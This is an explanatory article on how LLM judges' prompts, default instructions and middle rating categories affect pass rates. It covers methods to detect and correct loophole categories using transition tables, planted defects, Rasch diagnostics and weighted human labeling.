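Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested how more detailed instructions affect LLM judges, using Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very hard questions. The judge saw each question, Gemini's answer and the correct answer, then returned "true" or "false". They combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort to make 60 judge designs. On average, the judges were right 96.5% of the time, and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the prompts.

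The shortest prompt contained little beyond the task. The longest included detailed rules and 14 worked examples. Several of the rules were strict about partly correct answers. The judge had to mark an answer false if it got any part of a multi-part question wrong or left a part out, or if its reasoning contained a critical error, even if the final result looked plausible. One rule was more lenient and required the judge to accept equivalent forms of the correct answer.

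With the longest prompt, "leniency" fell from 81.3% to 52.4%, a drop of 28.9 points. Leniency here is the share of a judge's errors that are false passes, so this doesn't mean that the pass rate fell by 28.9 points. If e is the error rate and L is the leniency, false passes make up eL of all items and false fails make up e(1 − L). The judge's pass rate therefore exceeds the true one by:

excess pass rate = eL − e(1 − L) = e(2L − 1)

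At an error rate of 3.5%, a 28.9-point drop in leniency lowers the pass rate by 2 × 0.035 × 28.9, or about 2 points. The effect is small because the judges made few errors of either kind.

The effect was much larger on harder cases. All 60 designs agreed on 429 of the answers, and at least 90% of the designs agreed on another 124. The remaining 47 answers were ambiguous. The table applies the formula to the published error counts.

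| Answers | Leniency, shortest prompt | Leniency, longest prompt | Excess pass rate, shortest prompt | Excess pass rate, longest prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 81.3% | 52.4% | +2.1 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| 124 with near agreement | 70.2% | 12.6% | +0.8 | −4.8 | −5.6 |
| 47 ambiguous | 82.7% | 72.5% | +25.0 | +15.1 | −9.9 |

The pass rate fell most on the ambiguous answers, where the judges made far more errors, even though leniency fell most on the answers with near agreement. If a test set consists mostly of borderline cases, its pass rate could change by closer to ten points than two.

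Over all 600 answers, the longest prompt produced almost exactly the right pass rate but more errors. Out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt, the judges made about 80 fewer false passes and 150 more false fails, so the two kinds of error nearly canceled out.

The answer key is a weak test of the judges' accuracy because it partly rests on their own verdicts. Where at least 90% of the designs agreed, the researchers took the majority verdict as correct. The change in the pass rate doesn't depend on this key. The longest prompt turned 2.5% of verdicts from true to false and 0.6% from false to true compared with the shortest, for a net fall of 1.9 points. Changing the reasoning effort also flipped 2% of verdicts, but about equally in both directions, so the pass rate hardly moved.

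The longest prompt lowered the pass rate for all ten models, by between 0.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4 points for GPT-5.6 Terra. The choice of model affected the pass rate more. By the same formula, Gemini 3.7 Flash's pass rate was 5.6 points too high across all its designs, and GPT-5.6 Terra's was 0.8 points too low. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the Gemini judge may have favored answers from a model made by the same company.

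The experiment can't show which rule made the judges stricter, because the longest prompt also added examples and a step-by-step procedure. The rule about missing parts is a plausible cause, but it would apply only to questions with several parts.

Definitions can also reduce the effect of a scale's numbers. In the same researchers' toxicity ratings, excluding the scale from −3 to 3 reduced the largest shift between scales from 0.93 points to 0.29. With the shortest prompt, 45% of the toxicity judges differed from the average human rating by more than 0.2 points, compared with 15% with the longest prompt, which described each score. Jo and colleagues found that a detailed rubric hardly helped, but they counted how many individual texts changed category, and those changes can persist even when the average improves.

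### When the default is a pass

Verma and colleagues had their judges score plans for using software tools as 0, 0.5 or 1, and instructed them in the prompt to "default to 1.0 unless a clear structural violation exists". A plan with a small or debatable gap should therefore get full marks, even though the rubric has a middle score for minor problems.

The researchers ran every judge with and without the correct sequence of tool calls. Without it, the judges became much more alike. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 92.6% of the time without it, compared with 79.1% with it. When the judges scored the order of the calls, their rates of agreement with a program that had the right answer varied across judges by 22 points with the correct sequence and by only 1.3 points without it.

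Verma and colleagues attribute this convergence partly to the default, which they say stopped the judges from telling good plans from bad ones. But both versions of the prompt contain the default and end by telling the judge to prefer 1.0, so the default alone can't explain why the judges agreed more in one condition than in the other. The wording is slightly stronger in the version without the correct sequence, where scores "MUST" rather than "should" default to 1.0.

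A more likely explanation is that the default matters more when the judge has less evidence. With the correct sequence available, a judge can see that a call is missing or out of place, which is a clear violation. Without it, few flaws are clear, so most plans get the default score. The prompt without the correct sequence was also more permissive in other ways. For example, it included an instruction to accept any tool that might plausibly help. To separate these causes, the researchers would need to run both conditions with and without the default and keep the rest of the wording the same.

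The judges' scores also converged less uniformly than the paper suggests. On whether a plan covered the whole request, the highest- and lowest-scoring judges differed by 1.5 points with the correct sequence and 2.8 points without it.

The researchers also tested a default of 0.5 instead of 1.0 on the hardest requests, without the correct sequence. The judges' average agreement with the program rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points on plans from the three strongest systems, by 4.1 points on plans from Llama-3.1-8B, and by 5.6 points on plans from SmolLM3-3B, the weakest system. This supports the researchers' conclusion that a default of 1.0 gives weak systems too much credit. It doesn't test their explanation for the convergence, because they report only the average across the six judges, not whether the judges diverged.

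This experiment measured agreement rather than pass rates, but it suggests how much the pass rate could change. Moving a verdict from 1 to 0.5 can improve its agreement with the program by at most 0.5. If every changed verdict moved this way, a 5.6-point gain in agreement means that at least 11% of the verdicts on SmolLM3-3B's plans changed. The pass rate would then fall by at least 11 points under the strict rule and stay the same under the lenient rule.

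### Instructions to withhold credit

An instruction that favors failing can have much larger effects. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to grade two university computer-science exams that human graders had already marked twice. The first exam had 570 students and a maximum of 35 points, and the two human graders differed by an average of 2.61 points.

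The standard prompt described the model as a "strict but fair teaching assistant". The harsh version described it as a "HARSH" one and added two rules. The first required the minimum defensible score for any task that was incomplete, had bugs or departed from the rubric. The second was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

With the harsh version, the average error of 14 of the 17 open-weight models rose above 8 points, about three times the difference between the human graders. Three of these models gave almost no points. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B averaged 0.00 out of 35 and GLM-4-9B averaged 0.56, compared with about 26 for the human graders. If the pass mark were 21, the human graders would pass a typical student, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B would fail practically everyone.

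The two rules increased the error far more than the harsh tone did. On three models that the researchers tested in detail, the word "HARSH" without the rules changed the average error by less than two points. The ban on partial credit alone made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B stop grading. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the rule about minimum scores led to a larger average error than the ban did, at 15.6 points compared with 12.9. Replacing "HARSH" with "FAIR" while keeping both rules still left Mistral-Small-24B with an error of about 25 points.

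Habibullah and colleagues considered whether the ban confused the models by contradicting the rubric, which assigns points to parts of each task. In two runs they checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions with a score of zero had written comments that listed partial credit. This fits the idea of a conflict, since the comments followed the rubric and the scores followed the ban. But removing the breakdown of points from the prompt made the scores worse, and the researchers leave the cause open.

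On the second exam, which 1,038 students took in another course, the same instructions made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate. With the standard prompt, 15 of the 17 models had marked too high, so a harsher prompt could bring them closer to the human graders. The more a model had over-marked, the more it tended to improve (the correlation between its original bias and the change in its error was −0.73). On the first exam, where no model had over-marked by more than 1.7 points on average, none improved.

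On the second exam, the harsh prompt improved results because its harshness offset the judges' leniency, so the improvement depends on how generous a judge was with that particular exam. An evaluator who tested only that exam could wrongly conclude that the prompt corrects lenient judges. The commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were much less sensitive to the prompt. On the first exam, GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.4 to 4.4 points, and none of the commercial models stopped grading.

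In a smaller study, *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026), six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini graded about 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions under two policies. The strict policy required explicit evidence and complete justification, while the generous one gave credit for valid ideas even when the notation or wording was imperfect. All six models' marks were closer to the human marks under the generous policy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in a student's total fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points.

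However, the correlation between Gemini's totals and the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With so few students, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for pass rates, because lowering the pass mark can correct for marks that are consistently too low but not for students ranked in the wrong order. Sapkota and Murshed added the generous policy after seeing that the first one was too harsh, so its advantage may be smaller on a new exam.

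### Judges that are stricter than people

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, found that larger LLM judges graded more strictly than people, despite LLM judges' reputation for leniency. Small models, by contrast, had rated search results as more relevant than people did. The researchers trained a language model to write research plans and compared its plans with those of the original model. Three machine-learning experts assessed each pair of plans for 100 research goals, and three LLM judges graded the same plans. Each goal had ten requirements, which a grader could mark as satisfied or not.

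When most experts marked a requirement as satisfied, the judges agreed only 22–49% of the time, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the plan. They agreed 89–98% of the time when most experts marked it as not satisfied. The table shows the results for the trained model's plans, with pass rates calculated from the published agreement rates.

| Judge | Agreed when experts said satisfied | Agreed when experts said not satisfied | Judge's pass rate | Experts' pass rate |
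|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.3% | 95.0% | 25% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.1% | 96.2% | 29% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 89.2% | 40% | 84% |

GPT-5's pass rate was 59 points below the experts' because it disagreed with them on 60% of the requirements, and only about 1% of those disagreements were false passes. The strictness also affected comparisons between the trained model and the original. The experts' pass rate was about six points higher for the trained model, and GPT-5's was about eight points higher, but Gemini's was about 40% for both.

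Goel and colleagues think the likely reason is that judges and experts treated partial fulfillment differently. The experts generally passed a requirement if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The judges had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven guidelines and could pass the requirement only if they found no violations. The guidelines covered problems such as vague details, overlooked flaws, weak justification and unnecessary cost. Suppose one requirement is that a method must work for many tools, and the plan promises this without explaining how. Many experts would pass it, but a judge that followed the guidelines would fail it for lack of detail.

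These results are good evidence against the idea that LLM judges are lenient in general, but they don't show that the judges were wrong. The researchers describe the experts as lenient, and a plan that only mentions a requirement may be of little use to whoever has to carry it out. The results also don't show that LLMs are naturally strict. Goel and colleagues found that smaller models were often too lenient when grading requirements directly, so they told the model that graded plans during training to list weaknesses first. This made it stricter and brought it closer to the larger judges.

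Goel's and Verma's judges were both supposed to pass work unless they found a violation. Verma's judges were supposed to count only clear structural faults as violations and ignore many other possible problems, such as incorrect values. Goel's judges had to look for seven kinds of flaw. Passing by default is therefore lenient only if the list of violations is short or the judge has little reason to look for them.

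### Two definitions of "satisfied"

Partial work tends to pass when the definition asks only whether an answer addresses the requirement, or when the judge must find a clear error before failing it. It tends to fail when the definition requires every part to be present and correct, or when any flaw on a long list is enough to fail it. Take the earlier requirement that a report on a bridge give its length and the year it opened. An evaluator could define "satisfied" in either of these ways:

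- **Partial work passes:** "The report addresses the requirement. Choose 'satisfied' unless something it says is clearly wrong."
- **Partial work fails:** "The report gives every fact the requirement names, and each one is correct. If any fact is missing or wrong, choose 'not satisfied'."

| What the report gives | First definition | Second definition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct length and year | Satisfied | Satisfied |
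| Correct length, no year | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Correct length, only the decade of opening | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Correct length, wrong year | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Neither fact | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

If all kinds of report were equally common, the pass rate would be 60% with the first definition and 20% with the second, even though the verdicts have the same names. The first definition would suit an evaluator who wants to know whether reports are on the right track, but it would make "satisfied" a loophole category for anyone who needs both facts.

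The second definition is strict because it names the facts that must be present, so the judge doesn't have to decide how severe to be. It doesn't tell the judge to be harsh or to withhold credit. A year that the judge can't check would still need a separate verdict, such as "cannot assess".

No study has compared these two definitions, and a judge may not follow either exactly. An evaluator can test them by having the same judge grade the same reports under each. If many reports with a missing year still pass under the second definition, the judge isn't applying the rule. A worked example of such a report may then help more than a stricter tone.

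## Detecting a loophole category from the judge's own verdicts

Before paying anyone to label answers, an evaluator who suspects that a category lets failing work pass can use saved verdicts, a second run and some altered answers to find out how much the category matters, where its answers came from and which faults end up in it. These checks narrow down which answers a person should read, but they can't prove that the category is a loophole, because that depends on the intended standard and verdicts record only how the judge applied the rubric.

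### Category shares and the pass-rule range

The easiest test is to report the share of verdicts in each category, along with the pass rates under the strict and lenient rules. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark of computer architecture questions, gives these shares for 28 models, so readers can work out the range between each model's strict and lenient pass rates.

| Model | Correct | Partially correct | Pass-rule range |
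|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.1% | 17.6% | 74.1% to 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 40.2% | 28.5% to 68.7% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 57.7% | 16.6% | 57.7% to 74.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 40.7% | 34.8% | 40.7% to 75.5% |

On the same text-only questions, the Qwen reasoning model leads the other Qwen model by 17 points under the strict rule but trails it by about one point under the lenient rule. *QuArch* uses the strict rule for its main results, so its middle category, "partially correct", isn't a loophole there. *QuArch* included the category partly to discourage the judge from marking nearly correct answers "correct". If another team reused the verdicts and counted "partially correct" as a pass, GPT-4o's score would more than double.

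A wide range shows that the pass rule matters, but a narrow one doesn't rule out a loophole, because the judge may have put the bad answers in the top category. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a judge's verdicts with reference labels on four multi-level criteria for chatbot replies. The judge matched the label exactly only 38–58% of the time, though it was within one level 85–93% of the time. Its verdicts also clustered toward the ends of the scale. A judge like this would leave the middle categories nearly empty even if many replies belonged there.

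Category shares also show which options judges rarely or never use. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rates factual errors from 0 to 4 in half steps, but its judges seldom used the half steps. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026), judges estimated the probability that a program would be accepted, and at least one gave only eight distinct values. As few as six of the 99 possible cutoffs made any difference.

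### Judging the same answers with and without the category

A transition table shows which verdicts the answers in a category received before the rubric changed, as long as the judge, the answers and the rest of the wording stay the same. Suppose a judge passes 600 of 1,000 answers when it can only pass or fail them. The evaluator then adds "mostly meets", and the judge returns 520 "meets", 230 "mostly meets" and 250 "fail". The transition table might look like this.

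| Verdict with two options | Meets | Mostly meets | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 520 | 80 | 0 | 600 |
| Fail | 0 | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Total | 520 | 230 | 250 | 1,000 |

The new pass rate is 52% under the strict rule, 63.5% with half credit and 75% under the lenient rule. The lenient rule's 15-point rise over the original 60% comes entirely from 150 answers that the judge originally failed. These answers make up 65% of the middle category and a fifth of the passes under that rule.

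The evaluator could not see this from the bottom row alone. If all 230 "mostly meets" answers had been former passes, the original pass rate would have been 75% and the lenient rule would have left it unchanged. If the other cells showed many answers moving from "fail" straight to "meets", the evaluator should suspect that the new option had led the judge to apply the top category more loosely.

Some verdicts change even when the rubric doesn't, so the evaluator also needs to run the original rubric twice. In *QuArch*, two identical calls to the judge gave the same pass or fail for 89% of about 65,700 responses. At that rate, a repeat run on the 1,000 answers would change about 110 verdicts. If half of those went from fail to pass and half from pass to fail, the pass rate would stay at 60%. Even if all 55 that went from fail to pass were among the 150, the other 95 would need another explanation.

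The same figures show how large a change in the pass rate has to be before it means anything. If b answers change from pass to fail between two runs of n answers, and c change from fail to pass, then chance alone gives the difference a standard error of about:

√(b + c) / n

With 110 changes in 1,000 answers, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is about one percentage point. Chance could easily produce a difference of up to two points, but not a rise of 15.

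The table uses the two-option verdicts as a baseline, but those verdicts can be wrong. In the research-plan study by Goel and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 was far stricter than the experts. If a judge is that strict, many of the 150 former fails might deserve to pass, and the "mostly meets" option would be correcting an error. Someone has to read a sample of the 150 to find out whether they do.

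### Asking the judge to choose

A variation that uses fewer calls sends back to the judge only the answers that received a middle verdict. For each one, the judge gets the answer and the criterion in a new call and must choose pass or fail. This resembles the follow-up that survey researchers used to find out what people meant by "neither". There seems to be no published test of it with LLM judges, so the details below are suggestions.

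The new call should leave out the first verdict, since a judge that sees its own "mostly meets" may just produce a justification for it. The question should also state the intended standard. With a question like "Is this good enough?", the judge may make up its own standard, and its answers would then be weak evidence about the intended one.

The evaluator should put the same question to a sample of "meets" and "fail" answers. If the judge passes 95% of the "meets" answers, 5% of the "fail" answers and 40% of the middle group, the follow-up question separates good answers from bad ones roughly as the rubric did. If the judge fails a third of the "meets" answers, the question is stricter than the rubric, and that alone may explain the middle group's low pass rate.

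Asking the question in a strict and a lenient version would show which answers depend on the judge's strictness. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested wording that an evaluator could borrow, using three rules that differed by a single instruction to grade the same responses. The conservative version counts a condition as met only when it is directly observable in the response, the permissive version accepts anything the response as a whole reasonably supports, and the neutral version adds no instruction. Suppose the judge passes 60 of the 230 "mostly meets" answers under the conservative wording and 140 under the permissive wording. Adding the 520 full passes gives pass rates of 58% and 66%, a much narrower range than 52% to 75%.

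The researchers also compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, and the ratings were more stable across the three rules in seven of eight settings. This is weaker support for finer scales than it seems, because their measure counts a one-point move in a rating as a tenth of a change and any change to a true/false verdict as a full change. The ratings could therefore have changed more often than the verdicts and still scored as more stable.

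A forced choice can't correct for errors the judge fails to detect. If the judge missed a false statement when it chose "mostly meets", it will probably miss that statement again under a forced choice.

### Planting known defects

To test for blind spots, an evaluator can take answers that fully meet the criterion, make several copies of each, and put one known defect in each copy. The judge grades every copy in a separate call, and the evaluator counts how often the judge assigns each kind of defect to each category.

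The invented results below are for the earlier criterion that a report on a bridge must give its length and the year it opened. They come from 100 good reports, each altered in five ways.

| Change to the report | Meets | Mostly meets | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded, with both facts intact | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Year replaced by the decade | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Year deleted | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Year changed to a wrong one | 15 | 40 | 45 |
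| Both facts deleted | 0 | 10 | 90 |

If the standard requires both facts, all 400 reports in the last four rows should fail. The strict rule passes 55 of them (14%) and the lenient rule passes 240 (60%), so "mostly meets" is a loophole for these defects. Tightening the pass rule won't be enough, because 15 reports with a wrong year still got the top verdict.

The first row matters because a judge that lowered its verdict after any edit would appear to catch every defect. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument formally and measures both kinds of response. Seven judges decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, before and after small edits. The researchers set the judges' cutoffs so that at least 90% of verdicts survived harmless edits. On average, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed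 after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it, a failure that a repeat run would not have revealed.

The judges' sensitivity was also 12 percentage points higher for edits that widened a claim, such as changing "this basin" to "all basins", than for edits that made it more confident, such as adding "substantially and consistently". An evaluator who planted only one kind of edit would get a misleading result for the category.

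Chen and colleagues had people decide which edits changed the correct verdict. An evaluator can avoid new labels by choosing edits that break the rubric by definition, such as deleting a fact that the criterion names.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, also used written rules to grade severity. She inserted 416 faults into records of AI agents working with patient files and assigned each fault to one of four levels of potential harm. For example, a dose ten times too high went in the top level, and a dose ten times too low went one level below. Six judges labeled each record safe or unsafe. Her main measure is the share of faulty records a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals it flags, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

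With the full record, the judges scored 0.75 on average. With only the agent's final answer, they scored about zero on faults that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct records. An evaluator should therefore check that the judge's input shows the defect before blaming a category.

Ghafouri found that the judges caught the most dangerous faults more often than the others, by 0.16 on the same measure. But nine of the 12 most dangerous faults were wrong doses, which the judges caught fairly easily anyway. To learn whether judges use a category for minor defects and "fail" for serious ones, an evaluator should vary the severity within one kind of defect, as with the decade, the missing year and the wrong year in the bridge reports.

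Her judges had only two verdicts, so the study can't show how they would have labeled the faults if they'd had a middle category. *EngTrace* (2025) comes closer to showing this, because its judges could label a step in an engineering solution as an error or as "Other". The researchers planted 60 conceptual defects, such as a misstated formula. None of the four judges labeled more than about a third of them as errors, but when "Other" also counted as a catch, the judges caught up to 33. If a pass rule failed only steps labeled as errors, it would let through defects that had changed the judge's verdict to "Other".

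This test is necessary even when a judge is accurate on ordinary work. Amin and colleagues planted single defects in programs that had passed a contest's checks. Claude and Gemini were statistically indistinguishable at predicting which real submissions the contest had accepted, but Claude scored 0.84 on detecting the planted defects and Gemini scored 0.75.

Planted defects can't show the true pass rate, because the evaluator chose how many of each kind to plant. Real reports, for example, might often leave out the year but almost never get it wrong.

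### Comparing the written reasons with the verdict

Many judges explain their verdicts, and sometimes the explanation describes a fault that should have led to a fail. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine whose explanations noted that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives a similar case from the Thai bar exam. One answer reached the right conclusion but never cited Section 1023/1, an exception for people acting in good faith. Claude wrote that this section was decisive on the facts and missing from the answer. It still put the answer in a tier for correct final answers with acceptable reasoning, as did Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro, which also noted the missing citation.

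Whether that tier is a loophole depends on how serious the omission is, and the human examiners disagreed about that. One called the omitted section decisive and gave the answer 1 point. The other two gave it 7 and 8, and one of them considered the section implicit in the reasoning. The explanations show which answers fall into the category, but the evaluator must decide whether those answers should pass.

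Reading every explanation by hand is slow, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses a second model as an auditor. The auditor receives the criterion, the explanation and the verdict. It accepts a "true" verdict only if the explanation supports every required part of the criterion, and a "false" verdict if the explanation identifies at least one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient.

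This kind of consistency check works when a rubric has two verdicts, but it would miss most loopholes in a middle category. A verdict of "mostly meets" is consistent with an explanation that the year is missing. For middle verdicts, the auditor instead needs to check whether the explanation mentions a fault that is disqualifying under the intended standard. The evaluator has to list those faults in advance.

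The auditor should also record which fault the explanation names. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether answers cited internet standards documents that newer ones had replaced. On 48 correct answers that cited the newer document, Claude raised some objection to 19 and Gemini to 22, but neither objected that the cited document was out of date. An evaluator who counted every complaint would have concluded that the judges raised false alarms on about two in five correct answers. Similarly, counting every complaint in "mostly meets" explanations would include many about style or missing detail that don't affect whether an answer passes.

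Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a judge's explanations are rationalizations after the fact. In seven of eight settings in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, explanations supported the verdicts more often when the judge gave the verdict first, possibly because a judge committed to a verdict writes reasons to fit it. That would hide the contradictions this test looks for. An explanation that names a disqualifying fault is therefore a good reason to check the answer, but one that names no fault doesn't show that the answer is sound.

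### Rasch diagnostics

Rasch models, which come from educational testing, can show whether a category covers its own stretch of quality between its neighbors. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to judges' scores from 1 to 5 for summaries. The model compares each category with the next one up:

log [P(category c + 1) / P(category c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the judge's severity, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and τ_c is the threshold between the two categories. The two categories are equally likely when θ − ρ − δ = τ_c.

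A graph of these probabilities against quality (after subtracting severity and difficulty) has one curve for each category. The table gives points on the curves for "fail", "mostly meets" and "meets", first with thresholds at −1 and 1, then at 0.5 and −0.5.

| Quality | Fail, mostly meets, meets (thresholds −1 and 1) | Fail, mostly meets, meets (thresholds 0.5 and −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 88%, 12%, 0% | 97%, 3%, 0% |
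| −1 | 47%, 47%, 6% | 74%, 16%, 10% |
| 0 | 21%, 58%, 21% | 38%, 23%, 38% |
| 1 | 6%, 47%, 47% | 10%, 16%, 74% |
| 3 | 0%, 12%, 88% | 0%, 3%, 97% |

In the second column, the thresholds rise, and "mostly meets" is the most likely verdict between them. In the third column, the thresholds are out of order ("disordered"), and "mostly meets" is never the most likely verdict. The same happened with some of the hate speech categories that Sachdeva and Boudol tested.

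Many analysts check categories against guidelines that John Linacre published in 2002 in *Optimizing rating scale category effectiveness*. Each category should have at least ten ratings, and the average quality of its items should rise from one category to the next. The thresholds should rise too, by at least 1.4 units on a three-category scale and by less than 5. The outfit statistic should stay below 2, because a higher value means the ratings in a category are more erratic than the model predicts.

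A table in *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) gives an example of a well-functioning rating scale. People answered a set of questions about mobile devices using four categories, and each category received at least 5,612 responses. The average measures rise with each category (−3.54, −0.23, 1.17, 4.07), the thresholds also rise in order (−2.25, −0.72, 2.97), and outfit stays close to 1.

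In *DRIVE-T* (2025), raters scored the difficulty of reading data visualizations on a six-point scale, and the last two thresholds were out of order, at 0.88 and 0.83. The researchers merged the two lowest categories and the two highest, which put the remaining thresholds in order. They point out that the model doesn't require ordered thresholds, so the merger was a choice about what makes a useful scale.

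Categories that work for people may fail for LLM judges, and vice versa. Sachdeva and Boudol merged some of the categories in their hate speech questions to improve the scale for human raters, reducing the humiliation question from five categories to three. For the nine LLMs they tested, all five of the original humiliation categories were in order. The questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide caused problems with both human and LLM raters. An evaluator should therefore rerun the diagnostics on the judge's own verdicts, even if the scale has worked well with people.

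These models need several verdicts on each answer, from different judges or on different criteria. With one judge and many criteria, a rough version of Linacre's check on averages takes a few lines of code. For each category of one criterion, the evaluator averages the scores that answers in that category received on the other criteria. If answers marked "mostly meets" score no better on the other criteria than answers marked "fail", "mostly meets" may include answers that should have failed, or the criterion may measure something different from the rest.

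A category can satisfy all of these guidelines and still be a loophole. In the plant example, even if "partially meets" had ordered thresholds, a survey that records species should fail every genus-only answer. Rasch diagnostics test whether the categories form a usable scale, but the pass rule sets where on that scale a pass begins.

### Tracking category shares across versions

A loophole can also open gradually, as the system under test or the judge changes. Suppose the next version of the system in the 1,000-answer example gets 520 "meets", 310 "mostly meets" and 170 "fail". Its pass rate under the lenient rule rises from 75% to 83%, although no more of its answers meet the full requirement. Going from wrong to half right may be real progress, but a reader would probably assume that more answers were fully correct.

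The middle category can also hide progress. In *QuArch*, GPT-5 without reasoning has a 20.0-point higher share of correct answers than GPT-4o and an 8.6-point lower share of partially correct ones, so its lead under the lenient rule would be only 11.4 points.

Switching judges can change the shares even more. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) had two models score the same 1,400 patent analyses on a five-item checklist for legal coherence.

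| Score needed to pass | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 81.0% | 27.2% | 53.8 |
| 4 or more | 97.9% | 70.1% | 27.8 |
| 3 or more | 99.8% | 96.0% | 3.8 |

Switching between the two judges barely changes the pass rate when the pass mark is 3, because nearly all of their disagreement is over scores that pass either way.

Different versions of the same judge can disagree too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider. All five upgrades changed how severely the judge scored the same essays, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a school changed judges between two year groups, a shift that large could look like a decline in the students' writing.

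Sunkavalli recommends keeping the judge on one version and regularly re-scoring a saved set of essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Measuring category shares takes a larger set, because each verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000. If 11% of pass-or-fail verdicts change between identical runs, as in *QuArch*, chance can move the pass rate by about 15 points in either direction on 20 answers and by about 5 points on 200.

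The saved set also helps show whether a shift comes from the system or the judge. Suppose the middle category grows from 23% to 31% in the same month that both change. The evaluator has the new judge grade the old system's saved answers. If about 23% of them still fall in the middle category, the growth comes from the new system's answers. If about 31% do, the new judge is assigning the category more readily, and the rise in the pass rate is not evidence of a change in the system.

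## Checking categories against human labels and correcting the pass rate

A judge's verdicts can show where the answers in a category came from, but finding how many of those answers should pass requires human labels. The evaluator draws a random sample from each category, mixes the samples together and removes the judge's verdicts and explanations. People who know the intended standard then mark each answer as a pass or a fail, and the evaluator calculates the share they passed in each category.

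In the 1,000-answer example used earlier to look for a loophole, the judge rated 520 answers "meets", 230 "mostly meets" and 250 "fail". Suppose people pass 95%, 35% and 4%, respectively, of the answers they read from these categories.

| Judge's verdict | Share of all answers | Human pass rate | Points added to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets | 52% | 95% | 49.4 |
| Mostly meets | 23% | 35% | 8.1 |
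| Fail | 25% | 4% | 1.0 |

The estimated pass rate is the average of the human pass rates, weighted by the size of each category:

0.52 × 0.95 + 0.23 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 58.5%

The strict rule gives a pass rate of 52%, half credit gives 63.5% and the lenient rule gives 75%. Nearly two thirds of the "mostly meets" answers should fail, but the lenient rule passes them all. Half credit comes closest, at 5 points too high. The strict rule is 6.5 points too low, mainly because it fails the "mostly meets" answers that people would accept.

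Without the weights, labeling 100 answers from each category and counting the passes would give 134 out of 300, or 45%, because failing answers would be overrepresented. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted average and shows that it is unbiased when the sample within each group is random. The judge's verdicts only sort the answers into groups, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

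*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia claims written by a language model, shows why a balanced sample can mislead. The researchers took 33 claims each from the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient evidence". Human labelers put 37, 24 and 38 claims in those categories. The researchers take the small increase in supported claims, from 33 to 37, as evidence for their overall rate of 68.4%. But their published rates imply that only about 1% of all claims were refuted, compared with a third of the sample, so errors that cancel out in the sample may not cancel out in the full set.

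### What the labelers see and decide

In *LLMpedia*, the human expert saw the judge's verdict and said whether they agreed with it. People may go along with a verdict they have already seen, especially in close cases. *A-TMA* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, hid the judge's label from the person checking 100 answers. The person and the judge agreed on 80% of them.

The *A-TMA* checker chose from the judge's three labels: correct, partially correct and incorrect. This tests whether the judge applies the rubric as a person would, but not whether partially correct answers should pass. Agreement rose to 93% when "partially correct" and "correct" both counted as acceptable, though merging labels can never lower agreement. Many of the remaining disagreements were over partial credit, including answers that named the right thing but left out a required qualifier. If the qualifier is required,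 a labeler asked for a pass or a fail should fail those answers.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate human pass rates for real categories. Two people labeled 70 medical claims, each paired with a quotation meant to support it. The judge had called 30 of the claims fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. If only full support counts as a pass, both people passed all 30 claims that the judge called fully supported. They passed four and five of the 30 it called partially supported, and zero and one of the remaining 10. Under that standard, counting the judge's partially supported claims as passes would let through at least 25 failing claims out of 30.

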